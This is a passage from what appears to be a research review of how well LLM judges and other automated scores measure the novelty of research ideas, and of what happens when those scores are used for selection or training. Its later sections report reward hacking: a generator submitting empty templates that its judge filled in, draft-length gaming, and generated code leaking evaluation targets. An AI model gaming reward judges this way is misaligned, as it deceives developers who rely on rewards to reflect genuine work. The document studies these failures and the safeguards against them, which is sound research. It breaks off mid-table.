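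Collecting more ratings would not solve this. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, a prize competition launched in September 2025, judged tools by how well they matched experts' novelty scores, using more than 40,000 raters and nearly 38,000 publications. Averaging this many ratings can cancel out random disagreement, but if most experts see good papers as more novel, the average will contain the same bias. Adding copies of papers to the pool would be an easy further test of the winning tools. Failing it would show that a tool does not compare papers with earlier work in the way a novelty score requires, though passing would not show that the tool measures novelty well.

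## Agreement with human experts

Experts often disagree about how novel an idea is, which limits how closely any score can match their judgements. An automated judge that agrees with experts 65 per cent of the time may be poor or nearly as good as possible, depending on how often the experts agree with one another.

### How often experts agree

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, estimated agreement among peer reviewers from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computing. They paired submissions to the same conference and ranked each pair using one reviewer's score for each paper. They then checked whether the scores of two other reviewers gave the same order. The orders matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

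A simple model shows what this means for an automated score. Suppose each ordering is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Two orderings match if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61

which gives p = 0.73. A perfect score, one that always put the better paper first, would then match a given ordering only 73 per cent of the time. If some pairs are harder than others, the limit is lower still.

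The 61 per cent figure is only a rough guide to agreement on novelty, because it comes from papers' overall scores. The two papers in a pair also had different reviewers, so a lenient reviewer could lift a weak paper above a better one. Experts who each compared both papers would probably agree more often.

In other studies, human raters judged novelty itself. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had biomedical AI researchers choose the more novel of two proposed solutions, and also reanalysed the ratings that Si and colleagues had collected from language technology researchers. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, asked industry experts to score product ideas that language models had derived from patents. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature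 on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three doctoral students rated 20 research ideas.

| Source | Task | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Choose the more novel of two solutions | Cohen's kappa 0.45 |
| Shen and colleagues, using Si's data | Does the idea score above 5 out of 10? | Same answer in 57% of cases |
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | Rate novelty against a fixed set of papers | Correlation 0.42 |
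| The same students | Rate novelty against the wider literature | Correlation 0.14 |
| Hirota and colleagues | Score innovativeness, language technology | Krippendorff's alpha 0.33 |
| Hirota and colleagues | Score innovativeness, materials chemistry | Krippendorff's alpha 0.46 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures are not directly comparable, but none is high. The students agreed much less when they had to consider the wider literature, perhaps because each knew different parts of it.

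Some of the disagreement among experts comes from consistent differences in their standards. Hirota and colleagues showed a language model up to nine examples of past scores before it scored a new idea. On most of the qualities tested, the model's scores matched an expert's better when the examples came from that expert than when they came from others. If the disagreement were only noise, the source of the examples should not have mattered. Averaging several experts' ratings therefore reduces random error, but it also blends their standards into one that no single expert may hold.

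### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

Bao and colleagues collected by far the largest set of expert ratings of generated ideas. They started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. From each preprint, a language model extracted the hypotheses and, separately, the research question with some factual background. The researchers discarded any background or question that revealed a hypothesis. One question was why group loans, in which all members are liable if one defaults, have higher repayment rates than individual loans.

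The researchers then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the question and background alone. They sent each author five hypotheses that differed as much as possible in meaning. The author rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and rated their own likelihood of pursuing each one. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, productivity, citations and past use of AI, but may have differed in their attitude to AI.

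Before rating anything, the scientists had to pass a short test that shows the study judged novelty against the supplied background, not the whole literature. The test's background on why pupils at urban schools do worse in science mentioned class size, so a hypothesis about class size counted as less novel than one about city life training the brain for fast responses. An idea published elsewhere could therefore correctly get a high rating, although a scientist who knew of it might well have rated it lower.

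The scientists also rated an idea as less novel the more closely it resembled their own hypotheses. An increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity went with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower. They rated such ideas as more feasible and more probable, and were more willing to pursue them. An extra point for probability raised that willingness by 0.31 points, while an extra point for novelty raised it by only 0.12, so willingness to pursue an idea is a poor substitute for a novelty rating.

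### How the automated scores did

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web, served as LLM judges and received the same rubric as the scientists. Deep Research did best, but none of the three reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The judges mostly gave scores in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use 1 and 9 where appropriate barely changed this.

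These correlations somewhat understate the judges' ability. Each scientist rated only five ideas, and some scientists are more generous than others. A judge scores each idea without information about which scientist rated it, so differences in generosity lower the correlation even if the judge ranks every scientist's five ideas well.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing ideas that the same scientist rated. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 pairs in which the scientist had rated one idea more novel, and checked whether each method favoured the same idea. Seven measures of novelty, including shared word sequences, perplexity and the cosine distance between an idea and its background, all did about as well as chance. Perplexities from four language models correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, but had little or no relation to the scientists' ratings. The three leading *reward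 models*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picked the idea rated more novel in 47 to 51 per cent of pairs.

GraphEval, one of the seven measures, did badly even though it learned from the scientists' own ratings. It connects similar ideas in a network and predicts one of four grades for each, from "reject" to "spotlight". The researchers scored each idea by adding up the probabilities of the three higher grades, which gives the probability that the idea isn't a "reject". This score ignores any difference between a middling idea and an outstanding one, so the test may underestimate the method.

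The LLM judges' results depended heavily on the form of the question. This table shows how often each judge picked the idea that the scientist had rated as more novel:

| Judge | Rating each idea separately | Choosing between the two |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

The judges could score below 50 per cent without rating the less novel idea higher, because they often gave both ideas the same rating, which counted as an error. A judge that tied on 40 per cent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest would be right 30 per cent of the time, which was Gemini's score.

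When Deep Research had to choose between two ideas, it agreed with the scientists on 61 per cent of 5,000 pairs, as often as the conference reviewers agreed with one another. With that many pairs, the result cannot be due to chance. But Bao and colleagues warn that the choices changed substantially when they swapped the two ideas or reversed the question, for example from "better" to "worse". The judge seems to have some ability to recognise what scientists consider novel, but not enough to trust its answer on a single pair.

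The sample contained few *null hypotheses*, which state that an effect or a relationship does not exist. All 26 models proposed them less often than the human authors did. Denying an effect that everyone assumes can be highly original, but Frias's results suggest that embeddings would place the denial close to the claim it denies. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well automated scores handle null hypotheses.

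### A model trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained their own reward model, starting from Qwen3-14B, a language model small enough to train on four processors. The model assigns an idea a number r, its reward, for each of three qualities: novelty, feasibility and probability. Training uses pairs of ideas from the same scientist. If the scientist rated idea a above idea b, and the ratings differed by m points, training reduces

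loss = −ln σ(r(a) − r(b) − λm)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and λ controls how much the size of the difference matters. Suppose λ is 1 and the model's reward for a is 2 higher than its reward for b. The loss is 0.31 if the scientist's ratings differed by one point, but 2.13 if they differed by four. Training thus pushes the rewards further apart where the scientist saw a larger difference.

The researchers trained one model for each field and a general model for all four. These are the percentages of held-out pairs in which each model picked the idea that the scientist had rated as more novel:

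| Field | Model for that field | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69 | 63 |
| Medicine | 67 | 62 |
| Social science | 64 | 63 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 63 |

Biology had the most ratings and gained the most from a field-specific model. In chemistry, which had the fewest ratings, the field-specific model did worse than the general one. Specialised training therefore seems to help only when there is enough data. Even the general model did clearly better than the untrained reward models.

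The model's 69 per cent and the reviewers' 61 per cent come from different tasks, so they do not show that the model is more reliable than a human expert, although Bao and colleagues say that their models exceed the human figure. Each idea in the survey had only one rater, its paper's author, so nobody knows how often a second biologist would have agreed. The model also learned from thousands of ratings of the same kind as those in the test, while a conference reviewer gets no such practice in predicting a colleague's scores.

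The model had another advantage because its prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses on the question. Scientists tend to find ideas like their own less novel, so the model could have done fairly well by favouring ideas unlike those hypotheses. That would help predict what a particular scientist will find new, but a pipeline that generates thousands of ideas usually has no human hypotheses for each question.

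### Similar reasons, different scores

Schopf and Färber built the RINoBench benchmark from ICLR reviews to test whether a judge can reproduce reviewers' novelty ratings on a five-point scale. A language model summarized each paper as a problem, an objective and an approach. The judge receives this summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 works the paper cites, then gives a score and a short justification.

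Reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty on four-point scales. To get reliable labels, Schopf and Färber dropped every submission with any two ratings more than one point apart, even if one was for technical novelty and the other for empirical novelty. This removed 2,875 of 6,410 submissions, or 45 per cent. The benchmark therefore contains the submissions on which reviewers mostly agreed, which should make their ratings easier to predict.

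The judges still did badly. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1 of the seven models, at 17.2 out of 100. None of the seven correctly identified a single one of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category, "not novel". Two simple strategies show how low these results are:

- Guessing at random, with each category as common as it is in the test set, would give a macro-F1 of about 20.
- Always answering 3 would be right for 87 of the 277 test ideas (31 per cent) and miss the correct score by 0.86 points on average. GPT-5 was right for 29 per cent and missed by 0.93.

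Macro-F1 penalizes judges that avoid the ends of the scale, so it may understate how well they rank ideas. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.14 with the reviewers' scores. In a test of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.12, so GPT-5's scores probably do track which ideas reviewers find novel, but very weakly.

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, published in October 2026, ran the same test on three versions of GPT-5.6, each with and without extra reasoning. The best macro-F1 was 23.4 and the highest correlation was 0.21, from different versions. Accuracy ranged from 32 to 34 per cent. Every version still had a larger average error than a judge that always answered 3. Extra reasoning raised the macro-F1 of the Luna version from 17.9 to 23.4 but lowered that of the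 Sol version from 18.7 to 17.3.

The models' justifications, by contrast, looked much like the reviewers' own. GPT-4.1 compared the texts and found that GPT-5 covered 90 per cent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 per cent of their points about what was new. GPT-5 rarely made anything up. Schopf and Färber conclude that models reason much like experts but fail to turn that reasoning into accurate scores.

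Two people can agree that an idea combines two known methods and still disagree about whether it deserves a 2 or a 4. But the similarity measure can overstate agreement. It divides the number of the model's arguments that find support in the reviewers' text by the number of arguments the reviewers made, capped at 100 per cent. If the reviewers made two points and the model stated one of them in two ways, it could score 100 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also scored 86 and 75 per cent.

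The benchmark also leaves out many of the arguments that would be hardest for a model to reproduce. Schopf and Färber kept an idea only if the summary or the cited works supported every argument in the reviewers' justification. This excludes cases in which a reviewer knew of earlier work that the authors had not cited. Liu and Zhai found that such cases are common in ICLR reviews.

### Judges that come closer to experts

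Shen and colleagues report much better agreement. They built their judge to score ideas from a generator that looks for analogies in distant fields, such as one between drug design and chess. The judge writes three search queries, ranks up to 45 papers by similarity to the idea, and reads the top ten before giving a score from 1 to 10.

Shen and colleagues tested this judge on 98 ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, half human and half generated. On ideas with at least two expert ratings, the judge's scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points on average, and the experts' scores differed from one another by 1.73. They conclude that the judge disagrees with experts no more than experts disagree among themselves.

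An average difference is a lenient test, however, because a judge can pass it by giving every idea the average rating. If ratings follow a bell curve and the correlation between two experts is below 0.5, such a judge will be closer to the experts than they are to each other, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two ideas.

The correlations are better evidence, since a judge that always gave the same score would have none. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' average ratings across 98 ideas, which is very unlikely to be chance. Some of the correlation could come from the judge recognising which ideas were generated, because the experts had rated those as more novel on average. When the judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict, it agreed with the experts' median rating on 60 per cent of the ideas, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 57 per cent of the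 time.

Shen's judge and human experts also agreed on which kind of generator produced more novel ideas. The judge gave analogy-based ideas average scores of 5.5 to 6.4, depending on the language model that wrote them. Ideas from a simpler method that also borrowed from other fields averaged 3.1 to 4.7. In a separate comparison of 50 pairs, 78 per cent of the votes by biomedical AI researchers favoured the analogy-based ideas. The researchers considered fewer of these ideas reasonable, however (67 per cent, against 86 per cent for the others). A judge can be useful for comparing the novelty of ideas from different generators like these even if it often errs on single ideas.

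Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, tested written comments instead of scores. They collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, with the reviewers' comments on novelty. Each model received the sentences in which the authors claimed novelty and had to write positive, neutral and negative comments. The benchmark compares the balance of these comments with the balance in the reviews:

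agreement = 1 − (sum of the absolute differences between the three shares) / 2

If the reviewers' comments were 60 per cent positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative, and the model's were 40, 40 and 20, agreement would be 0.8. The best result was 0.72, from a model trained on peer reviews. GPT-4o scored 0.71 when given some examples.

Comments with a similar balance can still make different points. No model covered more than 27 per cent of the reviewers' comments. A reviewer's comment counted as covered if at least one of the model's comments had a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more. This threshold may be too strict, since two comments can make the same point in very different words. Even so, Wu and colleagues conclude that current models have only a limited understanding of novelty. GPT-4o wrote fewer negative comments than the reviewers did, while the model trained on reviews wrote more.

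A high relevance score on such a benchmark need not mean good judgement, because the measure rewards comments that closely follow the claims in a paper. Human reviewers scored 2.8 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 3.7, probably because reviewers draw on what they know instead of restating the introduction.

### Why one judge can look both good and bad

Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, agreed with human ratings much more closely in one test than in another, using the same rubric. Its scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the reviewers' ratings on RINoBench, and 0.68 with the three doctoral students' ratings of 20 ideas against a fixed set of papers. With only 20 ideas, the true correlation in the second test could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, but even 0.3 would be well above 0.17.

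Differences between the labels probably explain much of the gap. The students used the same rubric as the judge and saw the same ideas and papers. The conference reviewers had read full papers and used a different scale that counted importance as well as novelty. The judge on RINoBench was therefore predicting answers to a different question, with less information than the reviewers had. The students belonged to the research group that ran the study, which may also have brought their idea of novelty closer to the one in the prompt.

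Averaging makes the students' result look better than it is. The correlation between two students was 0.42, so at first sight the judge, at 0.68, agreed with them far better than they agreed with one another. But the 0.68 compares the judge with the mean of three students, and a mean contains less random error than a single rating. If r is the correlation between two experts whose errors are independent, then even a perfect judge could expect these correlations:

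with one expert: √r

with the mean of n experts: √(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

For r = 0.42 and n = 3, these are 0.65 and 0.83. A judge as reliable as one more student would have an expected correlation of 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54 with the mean. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.68 and 0.54, and with only 20 ideas, this difference could easily be due to chance.

How researchers combine expert ratings can change a result even within one study. In Shen's test, the judge's correlation was 0.43 with the lowest expert rating each idea received and 0.25 with the highest. Its yes-or-no verdicts were right for 63 per cent of ideas when the correct answer was based on the mean rating, and for 47 per cent when it was based on the lowest.

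Agreement also depends on how much the ideas differ in novelty. Suppose a judge estimates each idea's novelty with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. The judge will order two ideas correctly 64 per cent of the time if their true novelty differs by half a point, and 92 per cent of the time if it differs by two. Bao's scientists compared machine-written answers to the same question, which may differ little in novelty. Sternlicht and colleagues compared highly rated papers with poorly rated ones, and their judges were right far more often. Neither result shows how well the judges would do on the other study's sample.

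Differences in format can affect agreement just as much. Deep Research's agreement with experts rose from 43 to 61 per cent when it chose between two ideas instead of rating each one. Models covered nearly all the reviewers' arguments on RINoBench and at most 27 per cent on NovBench. They had the cited literature on RINoBench but usually only the authors' own claims on NovBench. RINoBench also used a language model to identify matching arguments, while NovBench used an embedding. A figure for agreement with experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ideas the experts saw, what they rated and how the researchers combined and compared the ratings.

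### Fields with expert labels

Most expert labels for testing judges of research ideas come from machine learning and its close neighbour, language technology:

| Source | Field | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Schopf and Färber | Machine learning | Conference reviewers |
| Wu and colleagues | Language technology | Conference reviewers |
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | Language technology | Doctoral students |
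| Shen and colleagues | Language technology, biomedicine | Researchers |
| Hirota and colleagues | Language technology, computer science, materials chemistry | Industry experts |
| Bao and colleagues | Biology, medicine, chemistry, social science | Authors of the source papers |

Machine learning dominates these comparisons partly because its conferences publish their reviews, giving researchers thousands of free expert judgements. Those reviews reflect one community's standards. Schopf and Färber warn that their benchmark stresses technical and methodological innovation and may underrepresent theoretical contributions. A judge that learned to match the benchmark might undervalue a new approach to a familiar subject, the kind of originality that the humanists interviewed by Guetzkow and colleagues mentioned most.

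Bao's survey is the main exception. It covers 117 subtopics, but the humanities make up very little of it. History accounts for 0.8 per cent of the social science responses and religion for 1.0 per cent.

None of the sets in the table lists philosophy as a field. The nearest subtopic in Bao's survey is medical ethics, with 0.14 per cent of the medical responses. The survey would also have excluded most philosophical work, because the researchers dropped any paper from which they could not extract an explicit hypothesis. A paper that offers a new argument for an old conclusion, or a counterexample like Gettier's, may not contain one. Anyone who wants to score philosophical ideas would first have to find out how much philosophers agree about which ones are new.

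## Selecting and training on a novelty score

A pipeline that keeps only its highest-scoring ideas will keep some because they are novel and others because the score overrates them. How much this selection increases novelty depends on how closely the score tracks novelty among the candidate ideas.

### Choosing the best of n ideas

Measure true novelty and the score in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. An idea with score S then has an expected novelty of rS. If a pipeline draws n independent ideas and keeps the one with the highest score,

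expected novelty of the chosen idea = r × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 100, E(n) is 2.51. The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations:

| Correlation r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.14 with reviewers' ratings on RINoBench, and no LLM judge in Bao's survey exceeded 0.35. At a correlation of 0.35, the highest-scoring of 100 ideas would on average be 0.88 standard deviations more novel than the pool's average, at about the 81st percentile. Choosing from only three ideas with a perfect score would do nearly as well. About 18 per cent of the time, the idea chosen from the 100 would be less novel than the pool's average.

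These figures assume that the score is as informative at the top of the scale as in the middle, which is false for Relative Neighbor Density because it often reaches its ceiling of 100. They also assume that the ideas are independent, but most of the ideas Si and colleagues generated were near-duplicates of others, so a large n can be misleading.

The correlation must also come from ideas like the ones in the pool. If the candidates vary only half as much in true novelty as the ideas used to measure r, and the score's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.35 drops to 0.18.

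Random error in the experts' ratings, by contrast, makes a score look worse than it is. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.42, as the doctoral students' did, a score that correlates at 0.35 with one expert's ratings has an implied correlation of 0.35 / √0.42 = 0.54 with what the experts' ratings have in common. Selecting the highest-scoring of 100 items would then gain 1.35 standard deviations. But if the experts all tend to mistake quality for novelty, part of that gain is in quality.

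### How varied wording spoils the choice

A generator can lower r, the correlation between score and novelty, by varying its wording more. Suppose the raw score is the sum of true novelty, an effect of wording and other errors, all independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 6.16. Then r is 1 / √8.16 = 0.35. If the generator varies its wording enough to triple the standard deviation of the wording effect, the variance of that effect rises from 1 to 9 and r falls to 1 / √16.16 = 0.25.

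The highest-scoring of 100 ideas is now only 0.62 standard deviations more novel than the pool average, down from 0.88. Drawing 1,000 ideas would raise this gain only to 0.81. Yet the winner's raw score rises from an average of 7.2 points above the pool to 10.1, so a developer who looked only at scores would think the selection had improved.

The example optimistically treats wording as unrelated to novelty. If the ideas that the generator disguises through wording are mainly stale, a high score could even indicate low novelty. A generator may start disguising ideas without training, for instance in a pipeline like CoI-Agent that sends rejected ideas back for revision.

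### From selection to training

Selection only picks from texts that the generator already writes. If one output in 1,000 contains a flaw that wrongly raises its novelty score, about 10 per cent of batches of 100 will include such an output, and selecting from one batch doesn't make the flaw more likely in the next. Training can spread the flaw to every output, much as irrelevant text spread among models trained with a bonus for embedding distance.

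Developers accept this risk because training can achieve more than selection. In one test of *TIGER*, the reward model was trained to imitate the preferences of GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model. Terra then preferred the trained generator's idea to the untrained generator's in 60 of 76 comparisons. It did so just as often when the untrained generator wrote eight ideas and the reward model picked the best of them.

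### A judge that completed the answer

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to answer research questions with ideas. They took the questions from recent conference papers that the model could not have read. A judge compared each idea with the abstract of the paper its question came from, and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

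The reward therefore measured similarity to a real paper, not novelty. The researchers chose it because they consider language models better at recognising similarity than novelty. A match suggests that the generator can produce publishable ideas, since it had to reach the paper's idea on its own. But an excellent idea gets no reward if it differs from the paper's, and a matching idea would fail a prior-art check because the paper already exists.

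In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and levelled off near 1.0 by epoch 11. The generator had stopped proposing ideas and was submitting a template with placeholder phrases in place of the reasoning and the answer. The judge's prompt included the question and the real abstract, so the judge filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract and found a match.

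The reward curve alone would have looked like a great success. Salimi and colleagues discovered the flaw by reading outputs that had received a reward of 1, and fixed it by changing the judge. Over the project they tried more than 50 prompting strategies on 177 cases that seven experts had labelled, including some from runs in which the generator had exploited the judge. These are the results for four designs, with precision (the share of accepted ideas that really matched) and recall (the share of real matches accepted):

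| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Staged review, including novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts debate, a third model decides | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The researchers chose the last design, in which all three roles use the same underlying model. It misses 70 per cent of the real matches, but they consider that less harmful than a false reward, which can train the generator to use an exploit. The staged review stopped some exploits but led to new ones in which the generator manipulated the judgement of novelty.

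The perfect precision is based on few cases. The published figures imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were real matches and that the final judge accepted about 17 of them. With no errors among 17 acceptances, the true error rate could still be as high as 16 per cent. The researchers also refined the judge on these same cases, and a generator trained against it may produce texts unlike any of them.

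Experts rated the novelty of answers to 30 open research questions at 3.43 out of 5 for the model trained with the new judge, against 2.83 for the untrained model. Some of that lead may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel.

### Which errors training finds

A judge usually has many flaws, and training does not necessarily find the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed in November that developers can often predict the first one before training starts. A generator can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the relevant text by chance and the judge then accepts it. The researchers therefore multiply the two rates:

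exposure = outputs per training step × share containing the text × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose a judge wrongly rewards 5 per cent of outputs that restate an old idea in promotional language. If a fifth of the 1,000 outputs in a training step do this, the judge wrongly rewards about 10 of them. A bizarre text that fools the judge 90 per cent of the time but occurs once in 100,000 outputs would earn an average of only 0.009 wrongful rewards per step. Training will probably reinforce the promotional language first, although it fools the judge much less often.

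The generator exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the text with the highest exposure was the first to spread, whereas the judge's error rate alone would have identified that text in only 6. Every case involved hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward among the answers that training compares and so has a larger effect on the generator. Training on research ideas may carry a similar risk when rewards are rare, as they were in the first epochs of Salimi's run.

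The experiments used a small model that answered maths problems, and the researchers had to plant the exploiting texts in its earlier training because it almost never wrote them on its own. The prediction also covers only the first exploit. When Lyu and colleagues blocked that exploit, another took its place after a delay of only 10 to 20 training steps. If the result carries over to novelty, developers should test a judge on the kinds of text its generator tends to write, because a judge can reject every trick on a standard list and still score the generator's frequent restatements too highly.

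### Rewriting ideas before scoring

Many developers have trained generators with a safeguard, but *TIGER* is one of the few papers that also removes the safeguard to measure its effect. Before its reward model scores an idea, another model removes promotional wording and unsupported certainty. A quality judge also gives the idea 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities, including novelty, and each point below the maximum reduces the reward by 0.25.

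Terra compared ideas from the full system with ideas from versions that each lacked one component. It chose the full system over the version without a quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, and over the version without neutral rewriting in 45 of 76. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about 14 per cent of the time, so the evidence for rewriting is weak. The quality judge clearly helped, but the experiment removed all five qualities at once, so the effect of the novelty penalty is unknown.

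Terra was also a poor evaluator for this purpose. If its preferences depend partly on style, the version without rewriting would have learned to satisfy them, making rewriting look less useful than it is. Terra was also asked which idea it preferred, not which was more novel. Two doctoral students compared the full system with GPT-4.1, each using a generator trained to their own taste. One preferred the full system in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. Neither result is clearly better than chance, and the students did not assess the version without rewriting.

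Neutral rewriting may also fail to expose old ideas. A rewriter could leave "stochastic cohort silencing" unchanged because the term is not promotional. A rewriter could also change an idea's content, for example by filling in a vague proposal, as Salimi's judge did. The developers say that whether rewriting preserves content needs further evaluation.

### Separating feedback from reward

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, use one model to criticise a draft idea and a different one to decide whether the next draft is better. Their aim is to stop the generator from earning rewards by echoing the critic's phrases. As in Salimi's work, the scorer measures closeness to the idea in a real paper. The reward is the sum of the improvements:

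reward = [score of draft 1 − score of draft 0] + [score of draft 2 − score of draft 1] + …

If the scorer always gave the same draft the same score, the scores of all drafts except the first and last would cancel out, so writing a bad first draft would be rewarded as much as writing a good final one.

Early in training, Fan and colleagues' generator wrote extremely short first drafts, which made the later improvements look larger. It then wrote longer and longer drafts, which kept earning rewards. The researchers responded by penalising ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000. Separating the critic from the scorer had not prevented either problem, because the generator could still learn from the rewards what scored highly.

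The separation is also incomplete. The prompts for the critic and the scorer list the same warning signs, such as superficial technical detail, so following the critic's advice should also raise the score. The critic's prompt also includes the real paper's idea, so its comments could reveal part of that idea.

Fan and colleagues did not train a version without the separation, so the separation's effect is unknown. The training as a whole seems to have worked. Experts in law, education and biotechnology found the trained model's idea more novel than the untrained model's in 32 of the 40 pairs on which they reached a decision. They found it more novel than GPT-4o's in 24 of 41, which could easily be chance.

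### Comparing one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checks such as ClaimNov were built to evaluate ideas, but Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) used a similar check as a training reward in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. They trained models to write long research proposals from the titles of US National Science Foundation grants. A GPT-4.1 judge splits each proposal into separate ideas and compares them with retrieved papers. The reward gives equal weight to distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance.

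The proposal's feasibility score is that of its weakest part, since one impossible step can ruin a project. Its score for distance from earlier work is the average across its parts. A proposal with one old central idea and four new but trivial additions could therefore score well on distance. ClaimNov's separate verdict on the core idea is meant to avoid this weakness.

To measure originality, Kargupta and colleagues compared the proposals with plausible versions of the funded proposals that a language model had reconstructed from the grants' abstracts and later papers. Proposals from Qwen3-8B, the small model they trained, won 2.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 56.3 per cent after. Another judge, GPT-5.1, picked the winners. On a subset, it agreed with human annotators 72 per cent of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time.

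An extra reward for exploring new directions while planning raised the figure to 61.6 per cent, but lowered the proposals' predicted citation impact. One resulting proposal had a distinctive central idea and unverifiable numerical claims. All the trained versions used claim-level comparison, so the experiments cannot show whether it resists exploitation better than a single judgement of the whole proposal.

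### Several scorers and held-out judges

Requiring an idea to pass several different scorers should make it harder for the generator to get stale ideas through. If three scorers each pass 10 per cent of stale ideas and make independent errors, only 0.1 per cent of stale ideas will pass all three. If they all err on the same ideas, 10 per cent will still pass. Averaging the scores gives less protection, because one scorer's mistaken very high score can offset low scores from the others.

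Novelty scorers sometimes share errors. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, LLM judges and embedding distance both favoured the generated questions, while experts preferred the human ones. Running the same judge several times is a poor substitute for using different scorers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that majority voting did not reliably stop judges from being fooled by empty answers to maths and general questions. *TIGER* combines two scorers during training. In the version trained for Terra, both consider novelty, but they use the same underlying model. Combining several different kinds of novelty score during training remains a proposal.

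*Held-out judges* evaluate a generator but are not used to train it. They can reveal when the generator has learned the quirks of the training judge. Salimi, Fan, Kargupta and their respective colleagues all used different models for evaluation than for the reward, though not always from a different company. Fan's reward came from one Qwen model, and another Qwen model was among the five evaluators. A held-out judge cannot catch an error it shares with the training judge, such as a preference for confident prose. It also stops being independent once developers use its scores to decide which version of the generator to keep.

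### Expert audits and experiments

In these studies, reading outputs was the only safeguard that uncovered a complete failure. The outputs with the highest rewards are the best ones to read. If 10 per cent of them contain an exploit, someone who reads 20 has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If only 1 per cent do, the chance is 18 per cent, so a small audit works best once an exploit has become common.

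An empty template is also much easier to spot than an old idea in new words. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found copied ideas because they were told to look for sources, and auditors of a trained generator would need the same instructions. None of the training studies here reports such an audit. Their experts rated ideas or chose between two, so a well-disguised copy could also have done well.

Carrying out an idea provides evidence that doesn't depend on how the idea is worded. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that turns ideas for training language models into code, runs the experiments and uses the results as the reward. Training the idea generator on this reward improved the average result but not the best one, because the generator settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

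An evolutionary search did better. The generator received earlier ideas with their results and a prompt for improved or entirely different ones. With the same number of ideas, the search clearly beat drawing ideas at random and keeping the best. It raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent and cut the time for another training task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes.

Experiments also need protection from exploitation. Several times during development, the generated code exposed the model to the text it was supposed to predict. The developers then fixed the evaluation settings and blocked access to the evaluation code.

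Running experiments can filter out the nonsense that a distance score would reward, but it doesn't show whether an idea is new, so a pipeline still needs another way to recognise old ideas. The 69.4 per cent result, for example, came from a simplified version of the standard training method with carefully tuned settings, which a novelty check might reasonably reject. A philosophical argument or a reading of an archive may not be testable by experiment at all.

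### What a reworded idea can gain

How much a generator can gain by rewording an old idea depends on the kind of score:

| Kind of score | What rewording can gain | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
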